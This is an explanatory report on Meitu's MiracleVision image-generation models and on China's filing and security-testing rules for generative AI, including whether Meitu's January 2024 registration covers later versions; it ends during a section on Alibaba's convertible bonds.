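# Meitu's MiracleVision model and China's filing rules for generative AI

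## What is Meitu, and what is MiracleVision?

Meitu is a software company based in Xiamen, China, and listed in Hong Kong. It makes apps for retouching photos and producing videos. MiracleVision (奇想智能) is its family of AI models for generating and editing images and video, first released in June 2023. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under these and related rules, a company that offers an image generator to the Chinese public may have to file its model with the internet regulator, label what the model produces and take responsibility for its training data. Meitu (2025) says MiracleVision was registered under the Interim Measures in January 2024.

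### From a photo app to generative AI

Wu Xinhong, who signs company filings as Wu Zeyuan, founded Meitu in 2008 and released its first product, the photo editor Meitu Xiuxiu (美图秀秀), for PCs the same year. In 2010 the company set up a research group, MT Lab, to work on computer vision and AI. A mobile version of Meitu Xiuxiu followed in 2011 and the camera app BeautyCam in 2013, according to a timeline by the broker Tianfeng Securities (天风证券, 2023). In Meitu's *Annual Report 2023*, Wu told shareholders that users processed hundreds of millions of images and videos a day and that AI features enhanced about 83% of them. Meitu's AI features include older techniques such as facial recognition and image segmentation, so the 83% doesn't reliably show how much people use MiracleVision.

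The company also tried several other businesses. It sold its own phones until 2018, when it licensed the brand exclusively to Xiaomi. *美图“追风”AI* (2026), a profile in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), also lists e-commerce and short video. Meitu bought nearly US$100 million of bitcoin and ether in March and April 2021 and made a gain of US$79.63 million when it sold them, according to The Star's *China selfie app Meitu sells crypto holdings in big payday* (2024). Meitu's stock exchange notice, *Disposals of Cryptocurrencies (Ether and Bitcoin)* (2024), confirms that it had sold the whole holding by 4 December 2024. The gain inflated profit for 2024 and made 2025 look worse by comparison.

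Cai Wensheng, an early backer of Meitu, resigned as chairman and executive director on 1 June 2023, the date of the shareholder meeting in the company's *Poll Results of the Annual General Meeting* (2023). Meitu said he resigned because of his other business commitments. Wu, the chief executive, also became chairman, and eighteen days later he presented MiracleVision. He said Meitu had so far served everyday life and would now serve people at work. Beijing Business Today credits him with cutting fringe businesses from 2023. Meitu sold its influencer-marketing arm that year but didn't drop its cosmetics supply business until November 2025. Services to the beauty industry, mostly cosmetics supply, brought in 21% of Meitu's 2023 revenue.

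By 2026 Wu was using small internal studios to try out new products. *专访美图 CEO 吴欣鸿* (周, 2026), an interview for the business site 36Kr, describes studios with up to RMB10 million each. A team has about a month to take a product from proposal to release, and the product must reach US$100,000 in annual recurring revenue within half a year. Meitu's older apps are not allowed to send large numbers of users to the new ones, because Wu wants to see whether a product can grow unaided.

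In Meitu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Wu argues for keeping a model of Meitu's own. He says general capability soon becomes common to the whole industry, whereas knowledge of what users in one market consider a good picture builds up only where a large user base supplies feedback. A big model developer could still launch its own photo app, and Wu concedes part of this concern. He told Beijing Business Today that the large developers' capabilities affect how every company downstream performs. He points out that Meitu's photo, video and design revenue grew while general models improved, and it rose 31% in the first half of 2026. But that would also happen if better models were enlarging the market for everybody.

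### What the model does

MiracleVision's basic functions are generating an image from a text description, reworking an existing image, and turning a still image into a video. Meitu has also added narrower functions, such as extending an image beyond its original frame or changing only one region of it.

Meitu's main claim for MiracleVision is that it has a sense of aesthetics. In its launch announcement, Meitu (2023) called it the first large Chinese vision model to have one and named Asian portraits, traditional styles and commercial design as its strengths. Wu explained that the company had built a machine-learning system that scores the model's outputs for aesthetic quality, and that the scores help the model improve. Artists and designers also take part in development. The scoring system sounds like a standard technique in which a model is trained using scores from a second model that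 has learned people's preferences. But Meitu has not explained whether the scores guide training directly or only help staff choose good examples, or whose taste the scoring system learned.

Meitu has since narrowed its ambition. In the 2026 interim results, Wu wrote that the company's training is "deliberately narrow" and concentrates on relighting, makeup, hair and portrait detail, the operations that decide whether a picture of a person looks acceptable. He added that this lets a smaller model beat a larger one within its domain at a fraction of the training cost. That is plausible, since specialised models often do well on their speciality, but he offered no measurements.

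### Versions from 2023 to 2026

Meitu announced the first version of MiracleVision on 19 June 2023, along with six other products. Yicai Global's *Chinese Photo-Editing Site Meitu Soars After Unveiling New AI-Driven Products* (2023) reported the next day that the products would not enter internal testing until July.

Meitu launched version 3.0 on 9 October 2023, at its fifteenth anniversary party. The announcement (Meitu, 2023) gave no date for version 2.0, which must have come out in the sixteen weeks between the first version and version 3.0. Version 3.0 could fill in lighting, texture and style from a user's keywords, and it recognised photographers' terms such as "medium close-up" and "back-lighting". Meitu aimed it at e-commerce, advertising, games, animation and film.

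Meitu added video to MiracleVision with version 4.0 on 5 December 2023. Meitu (2023) listed four video functions (text to video, photo to video, camera movements and video to video) and four functions for designers (vector graphics, text effects, layering and typesetting). The company had added a "motion module" to its image generator and trained it on a video dataset. In such designs, the image model generates the content of each frame and the added module keeps consecutive frames consistent. Meitu planned to bring version 4.0 into its apps from January 2024, and it dates the registration to the same month.

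V5 followed on 12 June 2024. According to Meitu (2024), it used the company's own version of the diffusion transformer (DiT) architecture. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In a DiT, the noise is removed by a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Meitu said V5 handled images, video, audio and text and had more parameters than before, but did not say how many.

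The next whole-numbered version of MiracleVision took two years. Meitu explained in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* that it had largely completed the model's foundational training in 2024 and had since moved its research spending to specialised models and applications. Its main AI release of 2025 was therefore a product, the RoboNeo agent platform, which launched in July. Meitu (2026) described this as a shift from individual models to a "model container", which includes MiracleVision and models from elsewhere.

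V6 appeared on 17 June 2026. Meitu (2026) said that it uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, which saves computation by sending each input through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. It accepts text, images, video and audio, interprets requests and breaks visual tasks into steps. A mixture-of-experts model is a substantial redesign for a company that had largely finished foundational training two years earlier. Meitu has not explained whether it trained V6 from scratch, converted V5 or started from another model. Press coverage has not explained this either. The Securities Times (证券时报) article *2026美图影像节推八款AI新品* (2026) repeats the company's description almost point for point.

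### What Meitu has not disclosed

In its launch announcements and results, Meitu does not disclose the parameter count of any version of MiracleVision, the size or make-up of the training data, the amount of computing used, the architecture of the versions before V5, or any scores on public benchmarks. An outsider therefore cannot use these documents to compare MiracleVision with other image models, or to tell how much of one version was kept in the next.

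Meitu's accounts allow a rough estimate of the minimum it spent on training foundational models. Research spending rose 4.8% to RMB473.1 million in the first half of 2026, and Meitu said the rise would have been 11.1% without this training. If the company spent nothing on it in the first half of 2026, it must have spent about RMB25 million in the first half of 2025. Research spending rose 3.8% in 2025 as a whole, or 14.5% without foundational training. Using RMB25 million as the minimum for that year, the same calculation gives at least RMB107 million (roughly US$15 million) for 2024, about an eighth of that year's research budget. The estimate depends on Meitu using the category in the same way in both documents, and it excludes any spending in 2023.

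On quality, the company's best-known evidence is a blind test. Wu reported in the 2023 annual report that over 600 designers and image-app users in mainland China had taken part and that MiracleVision came first for aesthetic quality among popular generative models from around the world. His description leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge the result:

- which models, in which versions, MiracleVision competed against
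- who chose the prompts and the images, and how many there were
- how Meitu recruited the participants, and whether they were its own customers
- how they scored the pictures, and by what margin MiracleVision won

The result may well be true. Meitu tuned the model for Asian portraits, and a panel from mainland China judged the images only on looks, so the model had a good chance of winning. The result would still be weak evidence of how faithfully the model follows instructions, and it doesn't apply to the model in use today because the test predates V5.

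A contest offers slightly better evidence, because someone other than Meitu set the task. Meitu (2023) reported that its design tool X-Design took first place among 63 companies in two of three categories in a Taobao and Tmall competition for AI-generated product images. But X-Design also includes templates and manual editing, so the result cannot be credited to the model alone.

### How the model reaches users

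Most people use MiracleVision through Meitu's apps, several of which have changed their English names. The most direct way to use it is WHEE, which generates pictures from prompts. WHEE began on the web and gained a mobile app in December 2023. Wink edits video and is best known for repairing blurred or scratched footage. Kaipai (开拍), which Meitu first called Action in English, makes videos of a person talking to the camera, for users such as estate agents and insurance sellers. Wu told 36Kr that nobody planned Kaipai, and that staff built it around BeautyCam's teleprompter after noticing how many people used that feature.

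RoboNeo was an assistant for automatic retouching in 2023. Meitu relaunched it in July 2025 as an agent, a program that takes a request in ordinary language, splits it into tasks and chooses the tools for each. Other businesses can use MiracleVision without these apps. In December 2023, Meitu opened a commercial API, which lets other companies' software connect to the model. According to Meitu (2024), the model was open to industrial customers and partners by mid-2024.

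Designkit (美图设计室), which Meitu earlier called X-Design and then Meitu Design Studio, is the product that best shows the model in use. It makes pictures for online shops. In its simple form, according to Meitu's App Store listing for *Meitu-AI Photo Editor & Design*, the software cuts an object out of its background in about three seconds, and the AI then generates a new scene from keywords the user types.

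The current process, as Meitu describes it in its 2026 interim results, is longer. Suppose a merchant wants to sell a lamp abroad. She opens the E-commerce Design Agent and fills in a prompt that Meitu has already written, with blanks for the product category, picture size, sales platform and language. She then uploads photographs of the lamp. The agent analyses them, chooses a creative approach and generates the images. If the shade looks wrong, she can type a correction or fix it by hand, and she can save the finished prompt and style as a template for the rest of her stock. Since June 2026, a team of agents has also been able to research the market beforehand and help her check the images against the platform's requirements before delivery.

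This division of labour partly reflects the model's limits. Meitu writes the prompt because most merchants would write a worse one, and it keeps the manual tools because, in Wu's words, no model can "consistently arrive at the intended result from a single prompt". Clothing is harder still. Chen Jianyi, Meitu's product chief, told 36Kr that it is still hard for AI try-on for online shops to keep a garment consistent and reproduce its material.

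Designkit is still heavily used. Its product-photo feature had produced over 130 million pictures by February 2024, and in June 2026 Beijing Business Today put the tool's AI output at over 130 million generations a month. Meitu's English release of June 2024 gives Designkit's annual revenue as over RMB1 billion, but the 2023 annual report gives it as just over RMB100 million. The larger number is almost certainly a mistranslation of 亿, the Chinese unit for a hundred million, which is a good reason to prefer the exchange filings where they disagree with the English releases.

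Meitu said MiracleVision handled an average of 96.3% of calls to generative features across all the company's photo and video products from January to May 2026.

### Users and revenue

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (RMB million) | 2,996 | 3,859 | 2,213 |
| From photo, video and design products | 2,086 | 2,954 | 1,769 |
| Adjusted net profit (RMB million) | 586 | 965 | 652 |
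| Research and development (RMB million) | 911 | 945 | 473 |
| Monthly users at end of period (million) | 266 | 276 | 282 |
| Of these, in mainland China | 171 | 175 | 181 |
| Paying subscribers at end of period (million) | 12.61 | 16.91 | 18.44 |

The figures come from Meitu's 2025 annual results and its unaudited results for the first half of 2026. Revenue excludes businesses the company has since closed. Adjusted profit excludes items such as share-based pay and changes in the value of investments. Without the adjustment, profit from continuing operations fell 12.7% in 2025, to RMB698 million, because the cryptocurrency gain had raised profit the year before and because Meitu booked a large non-cash charge on bonds it issued to Alibaba.

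Meitu's growth now comes from persuading existing users to pay. Monthly users rose by less than 1% in the year to June 2026, while paying subscribers rose by a fifth. Wu emphasizes tools for work, but they brought in about RMB323 million in the first half of 2026, about 18% of photo, video and design revenue. Most of the rest came from people touching up their own pictures and videos. Nearly two thirds of Meitu's users are in mainland China.

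## What must a company do before offering an image generator to the Chinese public?

A company that offers its own image generator to the public in mainland China, as Meitu does, normally goes through two procedures with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the national internet regulator. It registers its algorithm, which is mostly paperwork, and lets officials test the model. A product that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs a simpler, local registration.

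### The three sets of rules

The recommendation algorithm provisions, which took effect in March 2022, cover algorithms that decide what people see online, such as those behind news feeds and search rankings. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) links them to the Communist Party's worry about Toutiao, a news app that used software to pick stories. The provisions created the registry that companies still use for algorithm filing. Article 24 requires providers to file within ten working days of launching a service. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, infers from this deadline that the drafters wanted a record of algorithms already in use rather than a permit system.

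A company has to file only if its service has "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation", which roughly means that it could spread views or get people to act together. The Interim Measures don't define the phrase, and the later rules use it too.

The deep synthesis provisions followed on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. According to Sheehan, regulators first worried about face-swapping videos, but the final definition also covers image enhancement. The provisions can therefore apply to a photo app that only edits existing pictures. If the app lets people edit faces, its provider must carry out a security assessment and remind users to get the consent of the person shown.

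These provisions also distinguish a company that serves users from one that supplies the technology. Both must file, and a company in both roles may have to file the same model twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and once for its products for businesses.

The third set is the Interim Measures of August 2023. Article 2 of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) applies them to services that offer "generated text, images, audio, video and other content" to the public in mainland China, so they cover image generators. The same article exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Meitu could, for example, let its own designers use an unfiled model for internal work. Selling access to other businesses is less clearly exempt, because Article 22 counts a company that offers generative AI through an API as a provider.

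Article 17 requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 recommendation provisions. The April 2023 draft had required a security assessment before any public launch, according to the Library of Congress' *China*, a summary of the final text. Under the final wording, a harmless picture tool might not need to file. But Bit Wise found that in practice officials generally expect public image generators to file, and industry insiders reported that officials sometimes expect the same of products meant only for businesses.

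All three sets of rules still apply. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists them alongside newer rules on labels, ethics review and AI companions. The overview puts film production and artistic creation outside the Interim Measures, but Article 2 only gives priority to any separate state rules on those activities, so a company can't assume that an image generator for artists is exempt. China still has no general AI law, though its economic planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

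### Why lawyers speak of a double filing

Article 17 mentions only the 2022 registry, which is for algorithm filing. But the CAC created a separate procedure for generative AI, and Chinese lawyers began calling the two a "dual registration system" (双备案制). In the newer procedure, generative AI service filing (often called large model filing), officials test the model before the public can use it.

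Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through both filings. They described algorithm filing as largely a formality and model filing as much harder. One said of the new procedure that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later". The text of Article 17 is therefore a poor guide to the work a company must do.

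### From application to filing number

A company that has built a text-to-image model would usually begin with algorithm filing. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), sets out the steps. The company first registers on the CAC's filing website. Once officials have accepted its details, it files the algorithm with four documents: a letter of commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.

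Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied the registry's user manual and found that companies must list their training datasets and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that companies had to hand over their code. The public sees little of what companies file. The first 30 published entries, from August 2022, were usually one page long, and the social network Weibo described its ranking of popular searches so vaguely that an outsider could have guessed as much.

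Model filing then goes as follows, according to the Guangzhou guide:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets the filing form.
2. It gathers the attachments, which include a security assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts for officials. Some accounts include the company's extra content moderation and others leave it out, so officials can see what the model does without it.
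4. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. The provincial office sends the application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time.
6. If the central CAC approves, it issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. If not, the company has to file again.

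Step 4 can take several rounds. Bit Wise reports that companies may have to fine-tune a model repeatedly before officials accept its behaviour. If an image model keeps producing a forbidden kind of picture, blocking a few more words may not be enough.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the documents, and about whether a company could begin a model filing or had to wait for the CAC to request one. Some had heard that the CAC used outside testing agencies. According to the guide, in Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, the company begins the filing and the provincial office does test. Meitu is in Fujian, where the office may work differently.

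After approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. The CAC's latest national notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), repeats this requirement. Article 17 also requires companies to report changes to a filing, but the notice records only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. AI companies update their models far more often than that, so most new versions probably don't lead to a published change.

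### Using a model that someone else has filed

Application registration (登记) is for products that directly use a filed model, through an API or otherwise. A typical case is a greeting-card app that sends its users' prompts to another company's filed image model. The Guangzhou guide requires much the same documents as for a model filing, but not the security assessment report, which is a large part of the work of filing. The local CAC office handles the registration, and the product receives a launch number (上线编号) instead of a filing number.

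The word "directly" matters because a company might train a filed model further on its own pictures, and the new version could then produce things the original never did. The CAC's notice doesn't specify how much a company can change a model before it needs a filing of its own. The 2024 security standard requires a provider building on another company's foundation model to choose one that has been filed, so a foreign model that nobody has filed in China would not qualify.

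### What the security standard requires

Companies assess themselves against a technical standard. The first version, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), came from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. It lists 31 risks in training data and model output. Eight concern "core socialist values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including rights over their own image. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful output in sensitive services such as medical information.

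A company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it can't use the source. It checks the data again after collection and then runs these tests:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, human check | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, software check | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
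| Model outputs, by human, keyword and classifier checks | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories, here acceptable and unacceptable. A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still meet the 90% mark. But the questions deliberately cover all 31 risks, and the standard defines model output as what the model produces before any further processing, so the finished service can block some of the bad answers.

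The standard also recommends a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The recommended minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so the company chooses which risks the rest cover. Falling short of these recommendations doesn't change the overall result of the assessment.

A company can submit its assessment report even if it has missed a requirement. It can record that it meets the standard in part and explain what it did instead or how it plans to comply. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does its own, its legal representative and the people responsible for security and legal review must sign the report. Officials then decide for themselves, using the standard as a reference.

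A full national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks, the 5% limit and the 90% mark for outputs, and adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its introduction lists filing and registration among its purposes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete hard and replace models quickly.

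### How the tests carry over to images

Both versions of the standard cover images, but much of the 2024 testing method suits a chatbot better. Manually sampling the training data is easy enough, since a person can look through 4,000 pictures as well as 4,000 paragraphs. The software check is harder. For a training set of a billion images, it would have to cover 100 million, and a keyword search would only work on the captions, so the company would need a classifier that recognises forbidden content in the pictures themselves.

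A company can still screen prompts for blocked keywords, but this won't catch an indecent picture generated from an innocent prompt. Photo editing is harder to screen because the user may upload a picture and type almost nothing. The company then has to inspect the upload as well as the output.

A company can use the test questions as image prompts and have people judge the pictures. The keyword check on outputs has no obvious equivalent for images, though a company could run it on any words in the picture or on a description written by another model. The standard lets a company mark a requirement as not applicable if it gives reasons, or use another method if it can show that the method is equally safe.

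The limit on refusals can also be applied to image generators. The questions a model should answer include ones about Chinese customs, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. An image generator that blocked every prompt for an ethnic minority's traditional dress would avoid one kind of complaint but could still fail this test. A company with a specialised model may leave out subjects the model doesn't deal with, but must then add them to the questions the model should refuse.

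Some risks are greater with image generators than with chatbots. For example, an image generator can show a real person somewhere they have never been.

### Registration or licence?

Angela Zhang and Sheehan disagree about how much control this procedure gives the state. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang, a law professor, calls the compulsory security assessment a licensing requirement but argues that it became less strict from late 2023. She bases this on interviews that December with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong, who told her that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch. Sheehan, by contrast, says officials began to treat registration "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's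 safety.

Bit Wise's interviews from April to June 2024 support Sheehan's view, at least for model filing. The lawyers interviewed described repeated tests before launch and said the CAC could keep a product offline until it was satisfied. A company can't formally fail, but it may have to keep adjusting the model and trying again for a long time. The Guangzhou procedure also supports Sheehan's view, since a model needs approval at two levels before it gets a filing number.

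Zhang's interviewees weren't necessarily wrong. Their description sounds a lot like application registration, and some of them may have been thinking of products built on filed models. They were also speaking several months earlier, and Bit Wise's sources said the procedure kept changing. The procedure isn't formally a licence, since Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with services that need an administrative licence under other laws, but for a company waiting to launch its own image model, the difference is mostly in name.

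Zhang has better evidence for her argument that the requirement has done little to hold back large companies. The CAC approved 11 companies on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. It is harder to tell how smaller companies fared, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. Bit Wise cites 36Kr's estimate that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process by May 2024. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

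The state can also act through app stores. Zhang notes that Apple removed about 100 generative AI apps from its Chinese store in July 2023 on the authorities' orders. Other companies that depend on app stores to reach their users could face the same risk. The removals are not evidence of how officials treat filings, because the apps were chatbots and the Interim Measures were not yet in force.

### How many services have filed

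One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said that by August 2024 the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised that month to improve the process and lower its cost. The November 2026 notice still describes the same two routes, model filing and application registration, and use of both has grown quickly.

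| Date | Completed filings | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2023 | 11 companies | – |
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two rows come from Zhang and Bit Wise, and the last from the CAC's notice. The other rows are CAC totals reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The totals are cumulative and don't show how many services are still running.

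Registrations have recently begun to outpace filings. In the first half of 2026, the CAC added 240 filings and local offices added 163 registrations. From July to October, there were 257 filings and 357 registrations. More companies may be building on other companies' models, now that there are over a thousand to choose from. The CAC's 2026 campaign against non-compliant AI products may also have pushed existing apps to register.

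Filings are concentrated in a few places. Beijing alone had 325 by 28 October 2026, about a quarter of the national total, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national totals combine image generators with chatbots and all other services.

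## What has Meitu filed, and which models does it cover?

The evidence that MiracleVision was filed comes from Meitu's own statements. In its results release of 15 March 2024, Meitu (2024) said that the model had "successfully registered" under the Interim Measures. The release doesn't give the registration date, the filing number or the name of the company that filed. Meitu later dated the registration to January 2024.

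The English word "registered" could mean the full model filing, algorithm filing, or the lighter procedure for products built on someone else's filed model. Meitu most likely means the full model filing, because MiracleVision is its own model and Meitu sells other companies access to it.

The claim is probably true. Meitu is a listed company and made it alongside its annual results. The CAC published its national list of filed services less than three weeks later, on 2 April 2024, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

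### What an entry in the national list reveals

Each entry gives the model's name, the filing entity, the territory and a number, according to DataGuidance's *China: CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services* (2024). Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the CAC's public records up to April 2025, cites a model from Alibaba's logistics arm with the number ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116. This number contains the province, the model's name in Latin letters and what looks like a date. If MiracleVision's number has the same form, readers could check Meitu's date of January 2024 from the number alone.

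Meitu probably filed through a mainland subsidiary, because the listed company, Meitu, Inc., has its registered office in the Cayman Islands, according to its 2023 annual report. If that subsidiary is in Xiamen, the entry should appear under Fujian province.

An entry for MiracleVision in the list would show that some version of it had passed by a certain date, and who was responsible for it. Entries don't show which version of a model officials tested, how the model scored, how many rounds of correction it needed or what the company wrote in its security self-assessment.

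### Meitu's place in the algorithm registry

Meitu should also have entries in the older algorithm registry. The 2022 recommendation provisions cover five types of algorithm, and Han Kun's overview lists "generation and synthesis" as one of them, so the registry covers image generators as well as news feeds. Under the deep synthesis provisions, Meitu is a service provider when someone makes a picture in WHEE and a technical supporter when another company's software calls MiracleVision through the API, so it could need at least two entries for one model. If any of its apps also use algorithms to select the posts or templates each user sees, those algorithms may need their own entries.

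The March 2024 release doesn't mention algorithm filings, so it doesn't show which Meitu companies filed, for which products or in which role. The CAC published its first deep synthesis list in the same week as MiracleVision's launch. TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reported that the list had 41 entries, some of them for image generation, and named Meituan among the companies. Meituan is a food delivery company whose name is easy to mistake for Meitu. MiracleVision was probably too new for that list, although Meitu's older editing algorithms could have been on it.

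The closest comparison may be Canva, an Australian company whose design software competes with Designkit. Trivium China found five Canva entries, including one for an image generator offered to other businesses. All five have the long numeric codes used in the algorithm registry, so none appears to be a model filing. A design company can apparently have several algorithm entries without filing a large model of its own.

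Public entries in this registry give more detail about an algorithm's purpose than entries in the model list do. They include a short description, whether the algorithm serves businesses or consumers, and the name of the app if it serves consumers. For example, the CAC's *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022) describes NetEase's news alert algorithm as picking stories using a person's past clicks and the tags attached to them. A similar entry for Meitu would link an algorithm to a particular app, which the national model list might not do.

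The numeric codes also show where the filing company is based. They begin with a government district code, such as 330110 for the part of Hangzhou where several Alibaba companies have filed. A Xiamen company's code should begin with 3502. Trivium China counted only 95 entries for Fujian, Xiamen's province, out of 3,739 in the two sets of records. But big technology companies often file through several subsidiaries, so some of Meitu's entries could be under other provinces and names.

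### Did the public use MiracleVision before the filing?

| Date | Meitu | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2023 | – | Deep synthesis provisions take effect |
| 19 June 2023 | Announces MiracleVision | – |
| July 2023 | Plans to start internal testing | – |
| 15 August 2023 | – | Interim Measures take effect |
| 31 August 2023 | – | CAC approves the first 11 companies |
| 9 October 2023 | Launches version 3.0 and invites people to try it on the WHEE website | – |
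| December 2023 | Launches version 4.0, the commercial API and the WHEE mobile app | – |
| January 2024 | Completes the registration, by its own account, and plans to start adding version 4.0 to its apps | – |
| 15 March 2024 | Says MiracleVision is registered and available in all its products | – |
| 2 April 2024 | – | CAC publishes its national list |

Between June and August 2023, the Interim Measures did not yet apply. The deep synthesis provisions did, but they allowed Meitu to file its algorithm up to ten working days after launching a service.

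Meitu probably gave at least some of the public access to MiracleVision between 15 August 2023 and the registration in January 2024. In October, about three months before the registration, it directed people who wanted to try version 3.0 to the WHEE website. The API opened a month before the registration.

Use of Designkit also suggests that people had access to the model before the filing. Designkit's product-photo feature had made 130 million pictures by the end of February 2024. To make them all after the filing, it would have needed to produce at least 65 million a month, about half of what the whole tool was producing in mid-2026. Some of the pictures were therefore almost certainly made before the filing. But Meitu doesn't specify in its description of the feature which model made them, and the feature may have used an older one in 2023.

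Meitu seems to have held back the wider release. On the day version 3.0 launched, Fan (2023), in *Meitu unveils MiracleVision 3.0 AI model for content creation*, reported that the model "will be" integrated into all the company's imaging and design products. Meitu did not describe that integration as complete until March 2024, after the registration. It may have been waiting for approval before giving the model to about 170 million mainland users, or it may have needed the five months to rebuild its apps.

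None of this proves that Meitu broke the rules. It may have limited access to WHEE enough that the tool didn't count as a public service, or it may have argued that a picture tool lacked "public opinion attributes". The API is a separate question, because its first customers may have used the model only internally. The procedure was also very new. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) cites a CAC report that only 64 services had been registered by December 2023. Many other companies must have been waiting to register products they had already announced.

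### Does a new version need a new filing?

Meitu has changed MiracleVision's architecture twice since January 2024, with V5 and V6. If the filing covers only the version that officials tested, it no longer covers the model people use.

The version officials tested may already have been out of date when they approved it. In *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, Qian found that the review of a newly developed model usually takes two to five months and that developers must finish the model before submitting it. If Meitu's review took that long and ended in January 2024, the company applied between August and November 2023, which suggests it submitted version 3.0 or earlier. Version 4.0, which added video, came out in December. Meitu could have given officials an early copy or updated its application, but nothing in its March 2024 release indicates that it did.

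Article 17 does cover changes. Han Kun's lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, point out that it requires companies to follow the 2022 procedures for changing and cancelling a filing as well as for making one. Under Article 24 of the 2022 provisions, a company has ten working days to report a change in the information it filed. The Guangzhou guide quotes the article's list of that information:

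- the provider's name
- the form of the service
- the field in which the company applies the algorithm
- the type of algorithm
- the self-assessment report
- the text for publication

The list doesn't include the version number. Meitu could replace the whole network behind MiracleVision and still have the same provider, the same type of algorithm and much the same published description. The self-assessment report would become outdated, though, because its test results describe a particular model. Read strictly, Article 24 would therefore require an update to the filing after almost every retraining. Under the 2024 security standard, which is more practical, companies are to repeat their own assessment after an important update.

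Few companies seem to report new versions. Qian found that the registries track model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. Regulators had intended deep synthesis filing to capture updates, but only a few developers refiled, all in 2022 and 2023. The CAC's latest notice fits this pattern, with one changed filing in two months.

V5 and V6 therefore probably operate under the original filing. It fits V5 fairly well, since V5 did the same kind of work as version 4.0 with a different architecture, though V5's handling of audio and text might have changed the form of the service. The filing is a worse fit for V6, which interprets requests and plans tasks in steps. A filing prepared in 2023 for an image generator is unlikely to have included tests of those abilities.

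Whether V6 needs a new filing also depends partly on its origin, which Meitu hasn't disclosed. If Meitu built V6 from its own work, it can reasonably treat the model as part of the same family. The argument for a new filing would be much stronger if Meitu modified another developer's open model and gave it the old name.

### The Alibaba deal

In May 2025, Alibaba agreed to buy US$250 million of convertible bonds from Meitu. The three-year bonds pay 1% annual interest, and Alibaba can convert them into Meitu shares at an initial price of HK$6.00 each. The shares closed at HK$7.66 on 19 June 2025, according to the brokerage analysts 林 and 夏 (2025), so conversion was already worth more than repayment.

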